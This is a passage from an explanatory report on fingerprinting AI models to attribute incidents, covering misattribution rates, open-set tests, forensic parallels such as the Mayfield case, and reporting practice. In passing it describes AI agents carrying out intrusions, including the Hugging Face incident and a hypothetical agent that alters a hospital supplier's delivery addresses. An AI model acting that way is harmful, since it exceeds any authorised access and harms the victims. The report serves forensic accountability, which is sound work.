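*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how attribution weakens as models become more alike. Given a single response, the classifier identified which of eight models from different families wrote it 81% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. When it had to choose between two Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, against 50% by chance.

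They then fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model with LoRA, which adds a small learned update to a model's weights. By applying between 5% and 100% of the update, they made a series of increasingly altered copies. The copies became easier to tell from the original as the update grew, but most neighbouring copies of the Llama model were nearly indistinguishable from each other.

More evidence can make up for a weak signal. If a classifier is right about 61% of the time on each of two models and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 responses is right about 99% of the time. If it is right only 51% of the time, matching that accuracy takes about 13,500 responses. Even near-identical copies can in principle be told apart if their output probabilities differ, but few incidents would leave enough text. Accuracy also depends on the task. In the eight-model test, it was 95% when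 the models gave arguments or advice and 36% when they rewrote a passage, which left them fewer choices.

Models with shared ancestry can sometimes be told apart. Modarres and colleagues' classifier distinguished three distilled students from their teachers with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6%. Ko and colleagues' system misattributed most students' texts to the teacher's family, but it had no samples from the students. An investigator who obtains such samples may be able to correct that mistake.

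Ruling out a clearly different candidate is much easier, and it doesn't require a complete list of candidates. The investigator needs only samples from that candidate under similar conditions, and a conformal test can then limit the chance of wrongly ruling it out. Sometimes a single token is enough, because a candidate that gives that token a probability of exactly zero can't have written the text, provided that the investigator has the right prompt and sampling settings and nobody edited the text. Such tests usually won't rule out close relatives of the true source, as happened with fine-tuned image generators, so the investigator may be left with a group of similar models and no way to choose among them from the outputs.

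## What share of attributions should be expected to be wrong?

An investigator who names systems from their fingerprints could be wrong 8% of the time or 68% of the time with the same method and the same kind of evidence, depending on how often the true source is in the reference set. Tests of classifiers don't measure that rate, and nobody has established it for real incidents.

### From error rates to a misattribution rate

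The *misattribution rate* is the share of named attributions that name the wrong system. It depends on four quantities:

- π, the in-set share: the proportion of cases in which the true source is in the reference set;
- a: the chance that the method names an in-set source correctly;
- m: the chance that it names the wrong system when the source is in set;
- f, the false acceptance rate: the chance that it names a known system when the source is out of set.

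The method can mistake one known source for another, which happens in a share πm of all cases. It can also name a known system when the source is unknown, which happens in a share (1 − π)f. It names the right system in a share πa. Dividing the wrong names by all the names gives

misattribution rate = [πm + (1 − π)f] / [π(a + m) + (1 − π)f].

Cases in which the method answers "none of these" don't count, because it accuses nobody.

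The image classifier that Livne and colleagues built provides realistic figures. Their threshold accepted 95% of images from known generators, so a + m = 0.95. It rejected 52% of images from unseen generators on average, so f = 0.48. They don't report how many of the accepted images the classifier named correctly, but its closed-set accuracy was 95.8%, so a = 0.92 and m = 0.03 are reasonable guesses. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with one image each, and half the images come from known generators:

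| True source | Cases | Right system named | Wrong system named | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In set | 500 | 460 | 15 | 25 |
| Out of set | 500 | 0 | 240 | 260 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 255 | 285 |

When π is 0.5, the classifier names a system 715 times and is wrong in 255 of those cases, a misattribution rate of 36%. The rate falls to 8% if π is 0.9 and rises to 68% if π is 0.2. With this classifier, a named system is more likely to be wrong than right whenever π is below about 0.35. For a rate of 5%, π would have to be at least 0.96.

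Making the classifier better at telling known generators apart would hardly help. If it never confused two of them (a = 0.95 and m = 0), the share of wrong attributions at π = 0.5 would fall only from 36% to 34%. Halving f instead would lower it to 23%.

Adding systems to the reference set can help more. Raising π from 0.5 to 0.7 with new samples would cut the rate to 33%, even if the classifier accepted every remaining unknown source, provided it stayed as accurate on the known ones. A longer list makes the known systems harder to tell apart, though, so the actual gain would be smaller. Adding systems that rarely cause incidents would also raise π very little.

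The answer "none of these" can be wrong too. In the table, 25 of the 285 rejections (9%) are mistakes. At π = 0.9, 45 of 97 rejections (46%) would be mistakes, because most of the images would come from known generators and the threshold rejects 5% of those.

### Hard sources and strict thresholds

The 0.48 figure gives equal weight to every test in which Livne and colleagues held out a generator. An investigator needs an f that gives more weight to the generators that cause more incidents. If people who make abusive images prefer fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), for example, most of the images an investigator sees will come from generators that are among the ones the classifier rejects least often. It accepted an average of 78% of images from the four SDXL fine-tunes. The highest rate for any generator was 97%, for Midjourney 6.

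The investigator can set a stricter threshold, but the study doesn't report how many known images it would accept. The AUROC of 0.896 gives a rough estimate, under the same bell-curve assumption used for the browser agents. A threshold that accepted 5% of unseen images would accept about 55% of known ones, and one that accepted 1% of unseen images would accept about 29%. These estimates are probably slightly optimistic, because the same assumption predicts that the original threshold would accept 45% of unseen images, and it actually accepted 48%.

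The table below assumes that about 3% of the accepted images from known generators get the wrong name at every threshold.

| Setting | a | m | f | Rate at π = 0.9 | Rate at π = 0.5 | Rate at π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection allowed | 0.958 | 0.042 | 1 | 14% | 52% | 81% |
| Original threshold, average unseen generator | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 8% | 36% | 68% |
| Original threshold, SDXL fine-tunes | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 11% | 47% | 77% |
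| Original threshold, Midjourney 6 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 13% | 52% | 81% |
| Strict threshold, average unseen generator | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| Very strict threshold, average unseen generator | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4% | 7% | 15% |

A stricter threshold yields fewer correct attributions. At π = 0.5, the original threshold gives 460 correct names and 255 wrong ones per 1,000 cases. The strict threshold gives 265 correct and 35 wrong, so the investigator loses 195 correct names and avoids 220 wrong ones. Many investigators would accept that exchange. The very strict threshold loses another 125 correct names and avoids only 25 more wrong ones. Using it makes sense only if a false accusation is at least five times as bad as an unsolved case.

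A stricter threshold may not lower the misattribution rate for a source like Midjourney 6. The original threshold accepted Midjourney 6's images slightly more often than images from known generators. If that holds at other thresholds, a stricter one will discard both at about the same rate, and the misattribution rate will stay near 1 − π.

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between the systems named. Suppose the reference set contains A, B and C, each of which causes the same number of incidents, and every unseen source resembles A. At π = 0.5 and the original threshold, the classifier names A about 398 times per 1,000 cases and is wrong 245 times, or 62%. It names B about 158 times and is wrong 5 times, or 3%. The overall rate is still 36%. Something similar happened in the speech study by Negroni and colleagues, where three known systems received most of the wrong matches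 for clips from ten unseen systems. The developer of a system like A therefore has good reason to object to an accusation that relies on the overall rate.

### Why more samples may not help

One incident often leaves many samples, such as the 400 rent emails. Combining them helps if the true source is in the reference set, because random errors tend to cancel out. On 25 known generators, Livne and colleagues' classifier was 91.9% accurate using one patch of each image and 98.9% accurate using 64.

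If the source is not among the candidates, more emails can make a wrong match look more certain, as a longer text can, because all 400 may resemble A's for the same reason.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem in evolutionary biology, where researchers often got near-certain support for family trees that could not all be right. They illustrate it with a fair coin and two wrong theories, one that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and one that it does so 60% of the time. The same numbers can describe emails. Suppose A opens 40% of its emails with "Dear", B opens 60% that way, and the true author, D, opens 50%. If x of n emails begin with "Dear" and the investigator considers only A and B, the odds of A against B are

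(0.4/0.6)^(2x − n).

D is equally far from A and B, so the emails should favour neither. But if 206 of the 400 emails begin with "Dear", only six more than expected, B gets a probability of 99.2%. With 400 emails, one of the two innocent candidates will get more than 99% about 58% of the time. Yang and Zhu calculate that this happens 73% of the time with 1,000 coin tosses and 91% with 10,000.

According to *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), when every candidate is wrong, nearly all the probability goes to the one closest to the truth once there is enough data. A slightly worse candidate can still look convincing for a long time. When Yang and Zhu changed the first theory from 40% to 42%, the worse theory still got more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. Far more data would have fixed that error, but in an attribution case where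 every candidate is innocent, it would only have replaced one innocent system with another.

The familiarity threshold gives some protection, but much depends on how the investigator uses it. The investigator could take a majority vote, rejecting the source if the threshold rejects most of its images. Livne and colleagues ran 50 tests with an unseen generator, and 25 of them used generators whose images the threshold rejected less than half the time on average. With enough images, a majority vote would therefore accept about half of the unseen sources, no better than the 48% accepted from single images.

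Comparing the number of rejections with the number expected from a known generator works better. The threshold rejects 5% of images from known generators, so it should reject more than 10 out of 100 such images only about 1% of the time. An investigator with 100 images could answer "none of these" whenever more than 10 are rejected. If each generator's average rejection rate applied in every test and the images were independent, this rule would cut f from 48% to about 9%, and the misattribution rate at π = 0.5 from 36% to about 9%.

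More samples can therefore be very useful, but they don't help with every new generator. The threshold rejected only 3% of images from Midjourney 6 and DALL·E 3, fewer than from known generators, so this rule would not show that those sources were new, however many images the investigator tested. The rule also depends on the 5% figure holding under the conditions of the incident. If a messaging app compressed all 100 images, the threshold might reject 20 of them even if the generator was in the reference set. The investigator would then wrongly rule out the right system, and testing another 100 images from the same app would lead to the same mistake.

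Attribution from agents' logs has the same problem. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, when Seed-2.0-Lite was the unseen model, it often looked more familiar than the known models. A longer log could therefore make an investigator more confident in the wrong model.

### Estimating how often the source will be new

If an investigator had a list of past cases with confirmed sources, *Good–Turing estimation* could give a first estimate of how likely the next case is to have a new source. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many more species they would find if they kept looking.

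Suppose the investigator has solved 20 cases. System A was responsible for seven, B for five and C for four, while D, E, F and G caused one each. Let n be the number of cases and M₁ the number of sources that appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next case comes from a new source is

M₁/n = 4/20 = 20%.

If the 20 cases were shuffled, the last one would come from a new source only if it belonged to D, E, F or G, which appear once each. The chance of that is 4 in 20. The next real case should have about the same chance of coming from a new source, as long as it comes from the same mix of sources. With only 20 cases the estimate is rough, since one more source appearing only once would raise it to 25%.

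*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* turns this idea into a test of whether a particular case has a new source. Using only the counts, the p-value is

(M₁ + 1)/(n + 1) = 5/21 = 24%.

An investigator working at the 5% level can't rule out a new source, so the list of candidates has to include "something new", which the paper represents with a placeholder called a joker. The paper also proves that no valid test using only the counts can give a smaller p-value.

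The content of the sample can help. The investigator trains a familiarity score on samples from A, B and C, the sources that have appeared more than once, and then scores the new sample and the samples from D, E, F and G. The p-value becomes

(1 + number of those four that look at least as familiar as the new sample) / (n + 1).

If the new sample looks more familiar than all four, the p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the investigator can rule out a new source. If two of the four look at least as familiar as the new sample, the p-value is 3/21, or 14%, and a new source remains possible. A score that can't distinguish a new fine-tune from its parent will also cause errors, although the test limits how often it wrongly rules out a new source on average.

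Without the joker, a method can fall far short of its target. The paper gives an example in which the next label is new half the time. A standard method that aims to include the right label in its list of candidates 90% of the time would then succeed at most 50% of the time. In tests on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the paper's own method met its 80% target, while the standard method fell short when it had few reference photographs and many faces were new.

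All of this relies on exchangeability, which bursts of new models break. Suppose the 20 cases all date from spring, and in June three developers release popular free models that cause half of July's incidents. The estimate is still 20%, but the real chance that a July case has a source missing from the spring list is at least 50%. The estimate can also be too high if the list is compiled during a burst and used in a quiet period afterwards, because the list contains many sources that have appeared only once. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* leaves relaxing this assumption to future work.

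A simple partial remedy is to go through the list in date order and count how often recent cases came from sources that hadn't appeared before. This would detect July's change by August, but it can't predict the next burst.

The list also includes only solved cases, so it will underrepresent new sources, which are harder to identify. If half of all cases go unsolved and most of those involve new sources, the true chance of a new source could be well over twice the estimate.

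Even a perfect estimate wouldn't equal 1 − π, because a source can be new to the list of past cases but still be in the reference set. Investigators can sample public models before anyone misuses them. A source can also be on the list but missing from the reference set. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion now appears on any list of past sources, but outsiders still can't sample it.

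### What incident databases reveal

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about harm from AI, is the obvious place to look for real values of π. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, puts the share at almost half of reported incidents.

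The two figures may cover different periods. The database also has no single label for an unknown developer. It uses "unknown AI developers" for some entries and vaguer descriptions such as "Deepfake technology developers" for others, so a count that misses some of these labels will be too low.

A system may be in set even when its developer is unknown. For example, a scammer may have used a well-known voice generator that any investigator could sample, but the journalist never found out which one. Suppose a third of developers are unknown, and every named developer's system is available to sample. Then π could be from 67%, if all the unknown systems are out of set, to 100%, if none are. With the image classifier's figures, the misattribution rate would be between 3% and 22%.

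That range is probably too favourable for the cases that need fingerprinting. The people involved usually know which product it was when a chatbot harms its own user, but not when a stranger sends a fake video. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts 148 incidents newly added to the database into themes. In the group on chatbots and self-harm or violence, nine of the first ten titles name the chatbot or its model, usually ChatGPT. In the group on scams and impersonation, only two of the first 25 titles name an AI tool, and both tools are platforms built for scammers, which may run on somebody else's model. Investigators need fingerprints mainly for cases like the scams, and for those cases alone the database is compatible with almost any value of π.

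The entries also can't serve as the random sample that Good–Turing estimation requires. Atherton, who edits the database, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. One cluster exists because Atherton looked into AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then worked backwards through local news. If many of those videos came from one generator, that generator would look far more common than it is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which now covers 1,600 incidents, also acknowledges sampling bias and notes that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of its classifications.

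The names that do appear may be wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the database lists developers and deployers as "alleged". Atherton told Booth that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but don't establish which tools the scammers used. A count of named companies would include Meta, although the scammers may have used another company's model.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger set of 9,001 incidents from three databases for *Whose Risks Count?*. To identify the company that provided each AI system, they used two language models, which agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the news reports usually identified a company clearly, but not that they identified the right one, because both models worked from the same kind of reports.

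Companies rarely confirm incidents themselves, at least in securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with filings by the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. They also note that the databases miss incidents that journalists don't cover and overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. Investigators are most likely to have sampled those companies' products, so an estimate of π from these databases would probably be too high.

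No published study seems to have measured the misattribution rate in real AI incidents. Measuring it would require cases in which investigators named a system from its fingerprint and recorded the name before independent evidence established the source. Estimating a, m, f and π separately would also require the cases that ended in "none of these". According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), incident databases don't contain activity logs or details of the system and its tools, so nobody can run a fingerprinting method on old entries and check the answers.

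### Plausible rates by type of case

Without a measured rate, an investigator can combine the error rates from published tests with a plausible range for π. The values of π below are judgements, and the error rates come from tests whose conditions are usually easier than those of a real incident.

| Type of case | Assumed π | Source of the error rates | Expected share of wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
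| Cloned voice, probably from a commercial service; naming the system's family | 0.8–0.95 | Negroni and colleagues; Neamtu and colleagues | 1–8% |
| Image, probably from a popular public generator; naming the exact generator | 0.8–0.95 | Livne and colleagues, average unseen generator | 6–14% |
| Text, probably from a public chatbot; naming the family | 0.7–0.95 | Copyleaks; Ko and colleagues on later versions, with no rejection | 2–41% |
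| Abusive or fraudulent image, possibly from a fine-tune; naming the family | 0.2–0.6 | Livne and colleagues, SDXL fine-tunes | 7–15% |
| The same image; naming the exact model | 0.2–0.6 | Livne and colleagues, SDXL fine-tunes | 37–77% |
| Log of an agent's actions in a known harness; naming the model | 0.1–0.5 | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 61–92% |

The range for cloned voices is probably too low for phone calls, which neither speech study tested. The range for text is wide because the studies disagree. Its low end uses Copyleaks' false acceptance rate of about 27%. Its high end uses Ko and colleagues' accuracy on later versions and assumes that the method never rejects a text. If the Copyleaks figure depends on which four unseen models were chosen, the upper part of the range is more realistic.

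The two rows on fine-tunes use the same evidence to support different claims. A wrong match to a sibling still identifies the right family, so the family-level error rate is much lower. The 7–15% estimate assumes that four out of five false matches stay within the family, a share that Livne and colleagues don't report. It also assumes that the reference set includes another member of the family. If it doesn't, every false match gets the family wrong too.

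The agent row gives the most pessimistic estimate, partly because the method is weaker and partly because π may be low. Its estimated error rates are a = 0.72, m = 0.23, and f = 0.90, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60. A low π is plausible because attackers can use private models, and the best-documented intrusion of 2026 came mainly from a model that no outsider could sample. But one case is weak evidence about the average, and some attackers use commercial products. Booth reports that in November 2025 Anthropic revealed it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. If π is low and the harness is also unfamiliar, nearly every attribution could be wrong.

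Other evidence can change π for a particular case. Suppose a seized server shows that an agent was almost certainly running one of two commercial models, and the investigator can sample both in the same harness. π might then be 0.99, and telling two models apart is much easier than choosing among 14. With a = 0.92, m = 0.03 and f still at 0.90, the expected share of wrong names falls to about 4%.

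## What have other forensic fields learned about a culprit missing from the database?

For decades, police have searched large databases of fingerprints, DNA profiles and faces, often without knowing whether the culprit was in them. In 2004, one such search led the FBI to jail an innocent lawyer for two weeks.

### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found two usable fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol, and an FBI examiner searched for matches in databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people.

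*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how an FBI examiner marked features on one print, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits, and the computer returned the 20 closest candidates from the criminal file. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file from a 1985 arrest, when he was a teenager. The examiner decided that Mayfield had left the print and, as was normal, did not compare the remaining candidates. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed with it.

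On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, although its investigation had found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI, and that same day the Spanish police identified the print as belonging to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

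Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so every candidate on the list was wrong.

### Why a bigger database produces closer wrong matches

The examiner had marked 15 points of agreement between the print and Mayfield's finger. Other FBI examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. The Inspector General considered this degree of resemblance extremely unusual, though nobody had systematically studied how often it occurs.

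Searching a large database makes a rare chance resemblance likely. Suppose one person in 10 million has a finger similar enough to a print to mislead an examiner. If detectives arrest an innocent suspect for reasons unrelated to the print, the chance that the suspect has such a finger is one in 10 million. If they search the prints of 47 million innocent people, an average of 4.7 will have such a finger, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. The computer ranks candidates by similarity, so it puts these people near the top of the list.

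Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a professional certification board, told the inquiry that 25 to 30 wrong identifications had come before the board. All but one involved candidates from a computer search. These cases fit the Inspector General's warning about close non-matches, but they don't give an error rate because they leave out the correct identifications that began with a search.

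The examiners could still have avoided the mistake. Under the FBI's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out a match, and the whole upper left part of the print didn't fit Mayfield's finger. The examiners attributed that part to a separate touch, possibly by someone else, even though the ridges flowed consistently across the gap. Their explanations for other differences were individually plausible, but the Inspector General found that together they required too many coincidences. The examiners had explained away evidence that their best candidate fit poorly, and a closed-set classifier discards the same kind of evidence.

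### How one conclusion affected the next

Once the examiners noticed the resemblance, they began to see features in the blurred print because Mayfield's finger had them. They also relied on tiny details, such as pores, none of which matched anything on Daoud's finger. The match therefore seemed to grow stronger without any new evidence.

It is less clear how far the first examiner influenced the others. Members of an outside panel called the later checks "tainted", and the head of the unit admitted that respect for two colleagues had biased his own review. The examiner who formally verified the match had left no notes and declined an interview. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to say that the first conclusion had swayed him. It gave weight to the court's expert having made the same mistake without pressure from FBI colleagues.

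That is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The expert, Kenneth Moses, knew what the FBI had concluded, and later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". An expert with no reason to please the FBI may still expect it to be right.

Mayfield's background may also have influenced the examiners. They didn't know his religion when they made the match, but by the time the Spanish police disagreed, the examiners knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. The head of the unit conceded that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about a suspect without that background.

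The Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see in a print before they look closely at a candidate's print. The Inspector General also supported blind checks, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer and some of the pairs don't match.

### Does a search weaken DNA evidence?

Statisticians can work out exactly how a database search affects DNA evidence because they can estimate how often an unrelated person would match a profile, but they argued about the effect for years.

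Suppose a crime scene yields a partial profile that a random person has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of sharing. A million people (N) could have left it, all equally likely, and the police database has profiles for 100,000 of them (n). A search finds exactly one match.

*The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) describes the two positions. A committee of the US National Research Council and the statistician Anders Stockmarr held that the search weakens the evidence, because each of the n comparisons could have produced a match by chance. They measured the strength of the evidence as 1/(np), which is 10 in this example, instead of the usual 1/p, which is a million.

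Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, argued that a database search makes the evidence slightly stronger because it also rules out everyone else in the database. They imagined a database of everyone on earth, where a single match would identify the culprit with certainty. Dividing the strength of that evidence by the size of the database would make the match worthless. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, explained why Stockmarr and the committee were wrong.

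The two figures answer different questions, and each has to be multiplied by its own starting odds:

| | Stockmarr | Balding and Donnelly |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the culprit in the database? | Is this person the culprit? |
| Odds before the search | 1 to 9 | 1 to 999,999 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | About 1.11 million |
| Odds after one match | 10 to 9 | 10 to 9 |

Either way, the chance that the matching person is the culprit is about 53%. On average, 0.9 of the 900,000 people outside the database would match by chance, so the odds are 1 to 0.9. Stockmarr's method also gives the right answer for the example of a database containing everyone on earth if the starting odds are included, because the culprit is certain to be in that database.

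*Forensic identification* (2012) gives a general formula. Let α be the probability, before the search, that this particular person is the culprit, and π the probability that the culprit is in the database. The odds after a single match are

α / [p(1 − π)].

The chance that the culprit is outside the database, 1 − π, enters Stockmarr's calculation through the starting odds, π/(1 − π), and Balding and Donnelly's through the likelihood ratio, (1 − α)/[p(1 − π)]. This chance can greatly change the answer. If the police had good reason to put π at 90% instead of 10%, the same match would give odds of 90 to 1, or a probability of 99%.

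According to *DNA database matches* (2020), the mathematics is settled, but which ratio to report is not. A court may think the case is certain if it hears only "a million", or hopeless if it hears only "ten", but in this example both ratios lead to the same probability of 53%.

Balding and Donnelly were right about the DNA evidence itself. If the police had tested one random person from the million and found a match, the chance of guilt would have been 50%, slightly less than after the search. But when detectives find a suspect by other means, they usually have more evidence than the DNA. If that evidence already made guilt 10% likely, the same DNA match would raise the chance above 99.99%. Balding and Donnelly accept that the overall case may be much weaker after a search, because such evidence may be missing, as it was against Mayfield.

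Storvik and Egeland show how an error rate can mislead. With the numbers above, about 8% of all searches would produce a single match to an innocent person. But only 17% of searches would produce exactly one match, so 47% of those matches would be wrong. A false acceptance rate and a misattribution rate also differ because they are fractions of different totals.

*Forensic identification* proves that enlarging the database can also make a single match less reliable. Suppose the database of 100,000 has a 50% chance of including the culprit. In the long run, 91% of single matches will be right. If the police add another 100,000 people and the chance of including the culprit rises only to 55%, then 86% of single matches will be right, because the new people add more coincidental matches than culprits. Adding thousands of rarely used AI models to a reference set could make single matches less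 reliable in the same way.

### Searches for faces that are not in the database

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-search algorithms on people who are in a database and on people who are not. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page about the tests by the vendor Neurotechnology, defines the *false positive identification rate* as the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate scoring above the threshold. NIST (2021) treats this rate as dependent on the threshold and the number of people in the database.

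The trade publication ID Tech Wire reported on a NIST test with 1.6 million mugshots. NIST set the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people not in the database returned a candidate. At that threshold, an algorithm from IDEMIA missed 0.16% of the people who were in the database. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from NEC missed 0.15% with false positives limited to 0.1%.

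NIST's largest test database now holds 12 million people, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026). If an operator kept the threshold from the smaller test and every comparison were independent, the false positive rate would rise from 0.3% to about 2.2%. Raising the threshold would lower that rate, but the search would miss more people who are in the database.

These low rates don't apply to every police search. NIST distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold above zero, from "investigation", which sets the threshold at zero. An investigation search is therefore a form of closed-set attribution, and it always returns innocent people when the person sought isn't in the database. The FBI's list of 20 fingerprints worked in much the same way.

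Detroit police made two well-known wrongful arrests after face searches. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after a search matched a still from a shop's security video to his old driving-licence photograph. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. Each time, somebody had picked the suspect's picture from a photo line-up after the search. These identifications were weak confirmation, because the search had selected people who resembled the person in the video, and anyone viewing the line-up could notice the same resemblance. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would not make arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that directly followed one.

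Neither arrest proves that the culprit was missing from the database, since a search can also rank an innocent person above a culprit who is in it.

### Which lessons apply to AI systems?

The formulas apply to AI systems, but the evidence is usually much weaker than DNA evidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues that Balding's view suits DNA, where a match can be 10¹² times as likely if the suspect is the source as if someone else is, and that Stockmarr's caution suits weaker matches in large populations. The formula for the odds after a search is the same in both settings, so the paper's argument is better read as advice about when the size of the search matters in practice.

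The difference is clearest in how much more likely a match is when the source is in the set than when it isn't. For DNA, this ratio is the figure of 10¹² divided by the number of profiles in the database. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) uses a database of about 14 million profiles, which gives a ratio of about 71,000. The other rows use IDEMIA's result on 1.6 million mugshots, the average for Livne and colleagues' image classifier, and the rough estimate for browser agents at an AUROC of 0.60.

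| Type of match | Ratio | Chance that the source is in the set, if it was 50% before | If it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNA profile | 71,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Face, good photographs | 330 | 99.7% | 97% |
| AI-generated image | 2 | 66% | 18% |
| Browser agent's actions | 1.05 | 51% | 10% |

The DNA row ignores laboratory mistakes and close relatives. Even so, a DNA match can overcome a low starting probability, unlike a match to an image generator.

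Relatives are a much bigger problem for AI systems than for people, because someone can quickly make many near-copies of a model, while people usually have only a few siblings and rarely an identical twin. *Forensic identification* shows that when a trait is more common in some groups than in others, its rates must be averaged, weighted by how likely the culprit is to come from each group. Suppose a fingerprint always fits the suspected model, fits 1% of unrelated models and fits 78% of the suspect's fine-tunes. If the only other possible culprits were unrelated models, a match would be 100 times as likely with a guilty suspect as with an innocent one. But if there is a 10% chance that the culprit is a fine-tune when the suspect is innocent, the average rate is 8.7% and the ratio falls to about 11.

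The same paper shows that ignoring uncertainty about how common a trait is overstates the case against a suspect. If the best estimate is p with a standard deviation of σ, the calculation should use p + σ²/p, because finding the trait at the crime scene is a sign that it may be common. An estimate of 1% with a standard deviation of 1% therefore counts as 2%. Tests on four or ten unseen AI models leave a lot of uncertainty about how common a trait is.

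People also change less than AI systems do. The FBI could compare a print from 2004 with one that police had taken from Mayfield in 1985. A developer can update or withdraw a model within months, and people outside the company may then be unable to collect new samples from it. Identifying a popular model also leaves many possible operators, whereas a fingerprint identifies one person.

Measured error rates also stay useful longer for fingerprint examiners than for methods that attribute outputs to AI systems. Researchers can give examiners prints from known fingers, without telling them the answers, and count the mistakes. Fingerprints will be much the same next year, so the result should remain useful. Known samples are even easier to make for AI systems, since a tester can generate thousands in a day, but next year's models may resemble the known ones in ways that no current test includes.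 Field records can't replace such tests for fingerprints or AI systems, because they include only the mistakes somebody discovered. That limit applied to the rate an FBI unit chief gave in testimony before the Mayfield error, which was about one wrong identification by the laboratory every 11 years.

Blind checking is worth copying, but it only stops one analyst's conclusion from influencing the other's. A real resemblance between systems can still mislead both analysts, as it did Copyleaks' three classifiers with DeepSeek-R1. Running the same software again does not provide an independent check. A useful second test would use different features and include samples from systems outside the reference set, so that "none of these" is sometimes the right answer.

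## What should an investigator report, and which records would settle more cases?

An investigator should report which systems remain possible and how often the method fails, and should name one publicly only when linkage evidence supports the match. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators who can see only a system's inputs and outputs still have no evidentiary standards to follow, and no agreed way to communicate uncertainty. The following steps would avoid most of the errors described so far:

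1. Preserve the raw log, its timestamps and any version numbers before analysing it. A provider can update a model without announcing it, and outsiders then can't repeat the test.
2. State the level of the claim: model family, exact version, harness, deployment or operator. A behavioural match alone can't identify an operator.
3. List every system in the reference set, with its version, harness, settings and sampling date.
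4. Include "a system not in the set" as a hypothesis, and consider close relatives of the suspect separately from unrelated systems.
5. Test the method on systems left out of the reference set, including the suspect's nearest available relatives. Whoever runs the test should not know which system produced which trace.
6. Report a likelihood ratio against each alternative, or the match score with the false acceptance rate measured at that score.
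7. Look for linkage evidence, and privately ask the suspected developer to check its records, before naming anyone.

The fifth step needs a lot of data. If 20 traces from a left-out system produce no false matches, its false-match rate could still be as high as 14%, because a system with that rate would produce none in 20 traces about 5% of the time. With 300 traces and no false matches, that upper limit falls to 1%. But 300 traces from one system reveal little about another, so the test should also cover many systems.

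Investigators also need tools that will process the evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

Labels can mislead investigators as much as fingerprints can. On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its account of third parties' roles, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An unknown party had deployed a harness involved in the incident and labelled it CyberGym, the name of an existing cybersecurity test. An investigator who relied on the label could have blamed the people who maintain that test.

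### A worked finding

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital supplier's ordering portal and changes 212 delivery addresses. The portal's log contains 640 events. The investigator has traces from eight models, all in the same public harness, and a closed-set classifier gives model A a probability of 96%. The first draft of the finding reads:

> Model A carried out the intrusion (96% confidence).

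But A's developer has given a newer version, A2, to a few customers, and the investigator can't sample it. The source could also be an unreleased model from any developer.

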